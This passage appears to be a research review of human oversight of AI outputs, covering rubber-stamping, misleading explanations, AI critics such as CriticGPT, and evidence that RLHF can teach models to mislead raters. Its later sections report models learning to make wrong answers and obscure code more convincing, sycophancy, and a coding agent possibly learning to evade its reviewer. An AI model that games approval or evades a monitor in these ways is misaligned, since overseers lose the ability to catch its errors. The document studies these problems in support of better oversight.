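| All items, unassisted | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All items, assisted | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| AI wrong, unassisted | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| AI wrong, assisted | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change where the AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. With three candidate answers, the number of items that people got right and the AI got wrong fell from about 500 to about 280. Dividing up the task raised overall accuracy by two points but had a similar effect on error correction.

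Hiding the AI's ranking didn't stop people from choosing its wrong answers. When the AI's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on the pairs of replies. They never saw the ranking, so they couldn't have been deferring to it. The explanation for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or whatever misled the AI may have misled them too.

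One pair of replies shows how an explanation can mislead without containing an obvious mistake. A user asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and one reply ended by asking whether these effects resembled what the user had seen in a film. The user had probably mentioned the film earlier, in a part of the conversation that the raters didn't see. All three unassisted raters preferred this reply, as the original user had. The AI reasonably pointed out that the question about a film seemed out of place, and all the assisted raters chose the other reply.

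The comparison has some weaknesses. Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. They also labeled cases "AI wrong" based on the answers the AI gave on its own, which sometimes differed from what people saw. For one set of factual questions, the AI could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting. Accuracy on that set fell by 26 points with three candidate answers, and some of that drop must have come from the assistant being worse without search. But the overall pattern matches Jain and colleagues' result, and it appeared with two AI models and two methods.

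The researchers also found and corrected two errors in their data that had distorted the comparison. Some questions had about seven unassisted ratings but only three assisted ones, which made the unassisted votes look better than they should have. On another set of questions, the software had rejected a quarter of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, while accepting nearly all the answers from the subtask interface. This accounted for most of the method's apparent advantage on those questions. Similar errors in other studies could easily produce or hide effects of the size reported here.

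### Which items should reach a person

Routing worked for Jain and colleagues because their AI's confidence was a good guide to its errors, which was not the case in the other two studies. Xu and colleagues found that people were right and the AI was wrong on 85 test items (8.9%). Their best routing method raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the AI alone. It sent just nine of the 85 items to people because the AI's confidence averaged 70% on the other 76.

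The problem was worst for deception, where the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On these items, none of the 39 confidence measures the researchers tried did much better than chance. Adjusting the scores to match the AI's average accuracy can't fix this, because the scores contain almost no information about which answers are wrong. Yet people had the most to contribute on deception, which accounted for about a fifth of the test items and a third of those that only people got right.

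Routing each item to either people or AI had more room to improve accuracy in Shi and colleagues' study. On 12.7% of all 3,957 items, unassisted people were right and one of the AI models was wrong, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy from that model's 65.3% to 78.0%. They tried 260 combinations of AI model, assistance, dataset and confidence measure. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, routing was on average 0.3 points worse than using only people or only the AI, whichever was more accurate.

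The study also found that assistance and routing can work against each other. A router that relies on the AI already uses most of its correct answers, so it gains little when an assistant persuades people to agree with them. But if the assistant persuades people to accept a wrong answer, the system loses a correction it can't get elsewhere. Routing removed most of the benefit of assistance where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, three candidate answers still lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Dividing the task lowered it by 1.7 points, which could have been chance.

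Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without a verdict, or asking for their judgment before they see any advice. They suggest testing both methods on answers that the AI gets confidently wrong. In Jain and colleagues' later wave, raters with the evidence display checked all 1,918 sentences, including those on which the AI was confident. But the researchers separated right verdicts from wrong ones only for the sentences on which the AI was unsure, so their results don't show how well evidence protects people from its confident mistakes. When an assistant is confidently wrong, the quotations it picks may all support its mistake.

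## Reviewers who approve AI suggestions without checking them

Quotations don't help reviewers who approve a model's output without reading them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that people corrected fewer suggestions when each correction took extra work. In another experiment, most people missed an instruction that the researchers had hidden in an explanation. Asking people for their own judgment before they see the model's seems to reduce over-reliance, but they like this approach less.

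### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues studied pre-annotation, in which an AI proposes labels and people correct them. It costs less than labelling from scratch, and the corrected labels often train later models. The researchers had 2,784 people in the United States review ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and people said whether it was correct. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves to control the errors.

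They varied three things independently, which gave eight groups:

- Some people had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as wrong.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Some people could earn a bonus of £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10%.

Four of the last seven suggestions each participant saw were wrong, and the researchers scored only those seven. Nobody saw an explanation, and nobody worked without suggestions, so the study shows how often people approved wrong suggestions but not how many errors they would have made unaided.

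People who had to enter the correct value made significantly fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others (p = 0.028), though this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for factors such as age and attitudes to AI. For accuracy to rise by two points while people accepted more errors, the share of correct suggestions they rejected must have fallen by about five points or more.

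The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject suggestions. Accepting one can be reasonable rather than lazy, because someone who can't find a better value in the table has some reason to think the suggestion was right. But the overall accuracy figures don't show the extra errors that people let through.

Beck and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. Rejecting a suggestion would then take no more work than accepting it, but the developer would have to pay a second person to look at each rejected item.

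### Errors that people check and still miss

Reviewers probably did check some of the errors they approved. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, which is long enough to look up a number. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they needed to understand the rules for counting emissions to spot. Telling reviewers to be more careful wouldn't help much with that last group.

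The bonus had no meaningful effect. It averaged 7.5 pence per person, on top of £1.95 for the task, so the result is weak evidence about larger rewards. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make people noticeably more careful either.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for demographics and time spent. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. These results are correlational, so making people more sceptical might not have the same effect. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers, who tend to like AI, may miss errors when they evaluate their own systems.

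Asking several people to review each item may not solve the problem, because according to earlier work that Beck and colleagues cite, errors in pre-annotated data are more systematic than errors people make when labelling from scratch.

### Less than five seconds on an explanation

Measuring how long people look at an explanation is a more direct way to detect rubber-stamping. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, people made a first prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. The AI was right about 11 students. About a quarter of participants saw no explanation. The others saw which facts about the student had mattered most to the AI's suggestion, shown as colours in the data table, as a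 bar chart or as text.

In part of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. People spent less than five seconds on this step in 44.8% of all cases.

The reviewers weren't careless about the task as a whole, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took over 20 seconds, probably because easy cases take less time. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was right and the AI agreed with it, so skipping the explanation there was a sensible way to save time.

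Reading explanations only when the answer looks wrong would be a worse habit for someone giving feedback on a model's rationale. That reviewer would never notice that a classifier was detecting pneumonia from a scanner's mark if its diagnoses looked right.

People spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them. They also spent longer on it if their first choice had taken longer. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. The type of explanation affected both measures:

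| Compared with no explanation | Time on the final choice | Odds of switching to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Colours in the data table | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (not significant) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times |
| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times |

Multiplying the odds by 6.5 would raise a 36% chance of switching to about 79%. The estimate of 6.5 for text is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 2 to 22. The researchers tested the bar chart and text in a later round with a different AI model, which may explain some of the difference. People who took longer to make their first choice were less likely to switch. Experience with AI reduced the effect of text from 6.5 times the odds to about 1.8 times.

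Overall, people switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. But text persuaded people without AI experience almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). For people with experience, the figures were 36.9% and 51.1%. The researchers didn't test these subgroup differences statistically, but the differences suggest that time spent on an explanation is a poor measure of scrutiny, because people can read a paragraph carefully without checking whether it is true.

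### Plausible reasons to reject a good proposal

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested written rationales on real decisions. MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, screens applications and sends the better ones to judges. The researchers had 228 people screen 48 proposals for a health equity competition. Seventy-two of the screeners were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and the rest were students or recent graduates.

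The language model GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting each proposal on five criteria. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, the AI's verdicts alone, or its verdicts with written rationales.

| Agreement with the AI | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Proposals the AI passed | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Proposals the AI rejected | 38% | about 60% | 65% |

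The verdict alone accounted for most of the increase. The rationale added about five points, and only where the AI recommended rejection. The rationale made no significant difference when the AI rejected a proposal on criteria that the screeners considered factual, such as whether a prototype existed. Screeners who saw a rationale followed the AI's recommendation 12 points more often when it rejected a proposal on a matter of opinion, such as whether it was good enough to be worth a judge's time. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

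Following the AI's rejection of a proposal is a mistake only if the proposal deserved to pass. In a later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues report that people made better decisions with AI than without it. Rationales made people more likely to follow the AI but didn't improve their decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version that compares the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Rationales led people to reject more proposals that the panel would have advanced, "substantially increasing false negatives".

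Wright gives no figure for that increase. Agreement across all the AI's rejections rose by only about five points, so a large effect would probably have to come from a minority of the proposals. The panel's decisions are also opinions, though presumably better informed.

The time limit may have contributed. People had two and a half minutes per proposal, and decisions took equally long in every condition. Each rationale was about 200 words, which takes most of a minute to read, so people who read one had less time for the proposal itself.

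Medical students who were paid for accuracy showed a similar pattern. Khanna, Wang and colleagues collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 students for *AI Transparency Paradox*. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

### When checking is worth the effort

In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they expect to gain from it. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) summarises their five studies, in which 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on the difficulty of the task and the explanation, and on the money at stake.

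A simple version of this account says that a person will check when

chance the AI is wrong × chance the check finds the error × value of fixing it > cost of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong on one item in ten, a check finds 80% of errors, and each missed error adds five minutes to the reviewer's later work. A check then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 300 = 24 seconds, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time. If the AI improves to one error in 50, the saving falls to about five seconds, and a 24-second check is worthwhile only if a missed error adds more than 25 minutes of work. An annotator who never hears about missed errors gains nothing from checking except the satisfaction of doing the job well.

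Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that as an AI's errors become rarer, the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply. An organisation might therefore rationally choose a less reliable AI to keep its reviewers engaged.

An explanation can make checking easier, for instance by pointing to the relevant line of a document, but it can also make checking seem less worthwhile by making the AI seem less likely to be wrong. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos discusses an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI's reading of a passage either by doing the task themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both methods were equally hard, so it was no surprise that people accepted the AI's answer.

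The account fits much of the other evidence. People in the student study spent less time on explanations when they had no reason to expect an error. Screeners could quickly check whether a project had a prototype, but had no quick way to check an opinion about its quality. In the emissions study, finding an error was less rewarding when it meant the extra work of entering a value.

Failure to check doesn't explain why people missed errors they lacked the knowledge to recognise. It also doesn't fully explain why some fact-checking raters still followed bad reasoning when they could earn double pay for accuracy. They had an incentive to check, but may have found the reasoning so convincing that they thought they already had.

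### Asking for a judgment first

One remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. By then they have done most of the checking, and any disagreement is obvious. Spillner and colleagues summarise three studies of this approach. Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that force people to think, including this one, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though people liked them less. Fogliato and colleagues found that people who judged first were less likely to agree with the AI. Green and Chen found that judging first made people and AI more accurate together. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, judging first also worked better in cases where the AI was wrong.

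The drawback is that people may hold on to their own mistakes. Spillner and colleagues used this order for everyone in their analysis. Participants kept a wrong first answer about half the time when the AI suggested the right one, and they still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the AI suggested a wrong one.

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer also can't reveal a mistake that both make. When the AI agreed with their first choice, people changed it only 0.68% of the time, so a developer could save some time by showing the AI's answer only when it differs from the person's. People's first answers would also give the developer labels that the AI hadn't influenced.

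### Planting errors

The developer could also mix in suggestions it knows are wrong. If reviewers know this and face some penalty for missing them, checking becomes more worthwhile. In the earlier example with one error in 50, making a tenth of all items planted errors would raise the overall error rate to almost 12%, and the average saving from a check to about 28 seconds. However, reviewers would spend a tenth of their time on items whose answers the developer already knew.

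Beck and colleagues propose placing such items throughout a task and adapting the task to how well people do, but no study seems to have tested whether this helps people catch more real errors. The three wrong suggestions at the start of their experiment are slight evidence that errors alone don't make people more careful. However, nobody told the participants that those suggestions were wrong, so those who missed the errors had no reason to become more careful.

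The test items would also need to resemble real errors. The instruction hidden in the student study tested whether people read every explanation. A developer who dismissed everyone who missed it would have lost 87% of a group that was doing the task reasonably well.

### Explanations that are quick to check

If people weigh effort against benefit, an explanation should help most when they can easily compare it with something in front of them. SmarterArticles describes two experiments by Cohen and colleagues that are consistent with this. In one, 100 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the shape that completed a pattern. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a language model's written explanation gave the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probability of being right. The differences in this measure across the four kinds of AI help weren't quite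 significant (p = 0.055), and each group had only about 20 people.

In the other, 80 people answered logic questions from a law-school admission test with an AI that was right 60% of the time:

| What people saw | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% |

Here, people also did better with the language model's explanations when the AI was wrong, answering correctly 47.5% of the time, compared with 35.0% with probabilities. If the groups were equal in size, the difference is ten answers out of 80, which could be chance, though the overall gain is much larger.

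The explanations may have helped with one task and not the other because readers can check a written claim about an argument directly against the argument, but have to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. However, the AI model and the style of explanation also differed between the experiments. Bansal and colleagues had found no significant benefit from explanations on the same kind of law-school question, so being able to check an explanation against the text isn't always enough. A better test would use one task and one AI, vary only how long the explanation takes to check, and record how long people spend checking it.

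## AI critics, and answers trained to win approval

A critic model describes faults in an output to the person reviewing it, whereas a fact-checking assistant that explains its verdict defends a conclusion it has already reached. A mistaken criticism leads people to reject good work, rather than to approve errors as a misleading defence does. Critics help people find flaws they would otherwise miss, but also report some that don't exist. They may become more necessary, because a model trained on raters' approval can learn to make the kinds of errors that raters don't catch.

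### Critics in use

AI critics are most common in programming. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI trained to review code. It can read a whole codebase and run the code. By late 2025 it was reviewing every proposed change at OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day outside the company. When it leaves a comment, the code's author makes a change 52.7% of the time.

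Developers ignore other AI critics more often. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from people. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 AI review tools and found that their effectiveness varied widely. Short comments that included code were more likely to lead to changes. All of these studies measure whether people act on criticism, which they may do even when the criticism is bad.

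Developers stop using a critic that raises too many false alarms, so Trębacz and colleagues accepted that theirs would miss some bugs. They want each comment to be worth reading:

value = P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take 30 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment that is right 60% of the time saves nine minutes on average, while one that is right 30% of the time loses three. For the automatic checks used in training, the team makes the opposite choice and tolerates false alarms to catch more mistakes.

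Recent experiments with people are less encouraging, though none used a model trained as a critic. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also saw GPT-4's suggestions for what to check. Experts had judged that whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one suggestion was likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer. But people with suggestions were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong.

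In the same team's other experiment, 192 people questioned a weaker model in conversation. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. But reading arguments for both answers first helped where the model was wrong.

A list of faults can also narrow a reviewer's attention. In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from a review that ChatGPT had written. According to *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), the AI review was counterproductive because the developers concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere.

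Several people who read the same critique may also stop disagreeing. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers using the same AI critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four reviewers are too few to establish a pattern, but shared suggestions also removed most of the benefit of voting in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

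### Training a critic on planted bugs

The best-documented critic is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe its training:

1. A contractor takes code written by ChatGPT, inserts a subtle bug and describes it as if they had found it in a review.
2. Models write several critiques of the altered code.
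3. The contractor ranks the critiques and rates whether each one catches the planted bug, misses other serious problems, or includes invented bugs and trivial complaints.
4. A reward model learns to predict the rankings.
5. The critic learns to write critiques that score highly on the reward model.

The contractors also tried to plant bugs that an existing critic would miss at least once in three attempts, so that the bugs wouldn't be too easy to find. Planting bugs makes critiques much easier to judge, because the contractor knows of one real fault in advance. When the researchers used only unaltered code, contractors agreed less about which critiques were good, and the resulting critics did worse in automated tests.

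Each of CriticGPT's comments is attached to a quoted piece of code. To test how much CriticGPT helped people, the researchers pre-filled contractors' review forms with its comments. Contractors could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. They often kept or deleted comments, and less often edited them or added new ones.

CriticGPT catches more bugs when it makes more comments, but it also invents more. The researchers control this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

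reward + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique that comments on two passages has a reward of 1.0 and one that comments on five has a reward of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique scores higher (1.2 to 0.9), but with a bonus of 0.3, the longer one does (1.9 to 1.6). McAleese and colleagues don't know which bonus would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have to collect feedback and train a model separately for each one, which they considered too expensive.

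### Flaws found and flaws invented

OpenAI's first large test of AI critics with people used summaries instead of code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary of some aspect of a text. Half the time, people also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model and could copy them into their list. With this help, they found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer.

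Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their writer had put there deliberately. The writers later checked whether people had found it and judged whether their other criticisms were valid:

| Deliberately misleading summaries | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

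With the AI critic's help, people made more criticisms, and the share that were valid barely changed, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. That increase is acceptable for someone compiling a list of faults to fix, but it matters more if the criticisms lower a rating that is then used to train a model. People's average rating of model-written summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 when they had the critic's help, and nobody checked whether the lower ratings were more accurate.

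Two years later, McAleese and colleagues compared code critiques written by CriticGPT, by contractors, and by contractors working with CriticGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. On planted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques over 80% of the time, and CriticGPT also caught substantially more of these bugs than the contractors did.

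Contractors using CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Jain and colleagues cite this as a case where an AI critic helped people but the team still didn't outperform the AI. The team's critiques included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone. The contractors seem to have contributed mainly by deleting bad comments.

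CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it flagged a problem, contractors looked at the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. The figure was 6% when a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique. This comparison probably exaggerates how much the critiques helped people find problems, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some contractors may also have accepted problems that weren't real.

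Neither study trained a model on the feedback people gave with a critic's help. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but they point out that critics could introduce their own consistent biases into the labels.

### When approval trains the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's judgments through a reward model. One reason OpenAI gave for building critics is that models trained this way may learn to produce outputs that look good but contain errors "we systematically fail to notice".

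Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried a general reward model, trained on public votes between chatbots, and a specific one, trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which roughly imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

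Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with the full story and three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes to run their own tests. Both groups saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Before → after RLHF | Stories, general reward | Stories, specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
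| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Change in overall approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |

The outputs became hardly any more accurate. With the specific reward, people judging the trained model's answers did worse than chance.

Before RLHF, the model's arguments often began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made its errors easier to notice. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to see. Students spent slightly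 longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazy.

### The dispute over that result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argue that the training was unrealistic. It cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received none of the story. Under these conditions the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, so training could only reward it for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

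They then repeated the story experiment with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. They didn't test the specific reward or repeat the human ratings. They also found that the programming setup had cut off about a third of the prompts and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

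The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information. They accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the study shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

That criticism seems right for tasks that a reward model can judge properly, but it doesn't invalidate the human ratings. The raters had the full story, and they approved far more wrong answers from a model that had learned only to sound plausible. A reward model without the story is also in much the same position as a rater facing an answer too difficult to check, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address. The study is therefore better evidence about that situation than about RLHF in general.

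*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating, while empty rhetoric, vague wording and other misleading language also became more common. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes this incident and earlier research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer responses that match their own beliefs. Chandna and colleagues attribute the cases in released products to training on users' reactions, which they distinguish from training on paid raters' judgments. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which biased preference data makes a model more sycophantic, and studies a way to reduce the effect.

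### Why this is worse than anchoring

A displayed income prediction or a written rationale can mislead people, but those experiments did not reward misleading them, whereas training on approval can. Suppose a model is right half of the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. The model could raise that rate to 70% by being right 75% of the time, or by staying equally inaccurate but making its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 60% of them. Both earn the same reward, so training will tend to favour whichever is easier to learn, and on a very hard task that may be making wrong answers more convincing.

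Persuasion also weakens the training that follows. At first, a right answer was 40 percentage points more likely to win approval than a wrong one. Once raters approve 60% of wrong answers, the difference is only 20 points, so training rewards correctness less strongly. Rewarding the model's written reasons can make them more persuasive too.

Raters can get worse at catching errors even if the model never learns to persuade them. Training removes the errors they notice, so most of the remaining errors are ones they miss. Wen and colleagues partly allowed for this by measuring false approvals only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Even so, they noticed that the trained model's programs contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

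A critic should help by lowering the approval rate for wrong answers. If it cut that rate to 20% in the example, a right answer would be 60 percentage points more likely to win approval than a wrong one. But continued training would then push the model towards errors that both the critic and the rater miss.

### Rewarding critics for flaws that check out

One response is to reward critics only for flaws that someone can verify. Saunders and colleagues point out that confirming a bug is easier than finding it. A critic could earn reward when a test fails, when a quotation contradicts the answer, or when it finds a planted bug, and lose reward for each bug it invents. It would then gain nothing by persuading the rater. Wen and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained the model being judged on whether its answers were actually correct. Its accuracy improved, and its wrong answers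 misled people far less often.

CriticGPT's training only partly follows this principle. Contractors knew about the planted bug, but the reward was based on their overall ranking of the critiques, so a convincing complaint about something else could still have scored well.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that planted bugs also differ from the ones models produce by themselves. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) instead provides five datasets, in fields from medicine to programming, in which experts have marked the errors in long solutions. The team built them because few such datasets exist. Outside programming, verification often means paying experts to check every item. For example, in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged individual criticisms of published papers for correctness, importance and evidence.

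Recognizing some flaws takes knowledge that isn't in the code or the question. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests in which AI reviewers looked for one planted bug per function. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time. When recognizing the bug required unstated knowledge of the field, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to interpolate between rates. In all five reviews of that function, the AI raised a different concern, about whether the data were sorted, and declared the code correct.

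Even an official solution may not settle whether a criticism is valid. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong code changes and found that most of their false alarms were about behaviour that the official fix shared. Some of those complaints might be trivial, and others might point out real faults that the project's developers also missed. Training that treats the official fix as correct would teach the critic to stop making either kind.

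The study also found that reviewers sometimes described a defect and approved the change anyway. One model's reviews named the defect in 16 of 28 wrong changes that it accepted. Someone who read those reviews could have caught errors they would have missed by looking only at the verdicts.

Checking a critic's claims can't reveal the flaws it leaves out. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without being able to describe the flaw, and saw no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. The omissions may also be systematic when versions of the same model write both the answer and the critique. *ACT as Human* (2025) got better results with a different model as critic, possibly because models tend to favour their own outputs.

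OpenAI's code reviewer shares an underlying model with the coding agent it reviews, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the agent is learning to evade it. Code authors act on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by the agent and 53% of those on human-written code. The team thinks these rates are close enough to suggest that the reviewer still works, but they don't account for bugs that both the reviewer and the author miss.

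Anyone who receives a critique also has to check it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, with AI judges, a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the critic was no better, the judges verified less after seeing a critique. One judge's rate of checking fell from 67–82%, depending on the format, to 16–31%. A post about the same work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, recommends testing in advance whether the judge treats criticism as a reason to check or simply believes it. People might behave differently, but the same test would be worth running on them.

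If raters can't judge a critique, another critic could criticise it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes repeating this step, and suggests that each round moves people's attention from details to more general principles, which they may find easier to judge. That could help raters spot a faulty argument. But if two critics disagree about how a bank calculates interest between two dates, another round of criticism won't help a rater who doesn't know the bank's rule.
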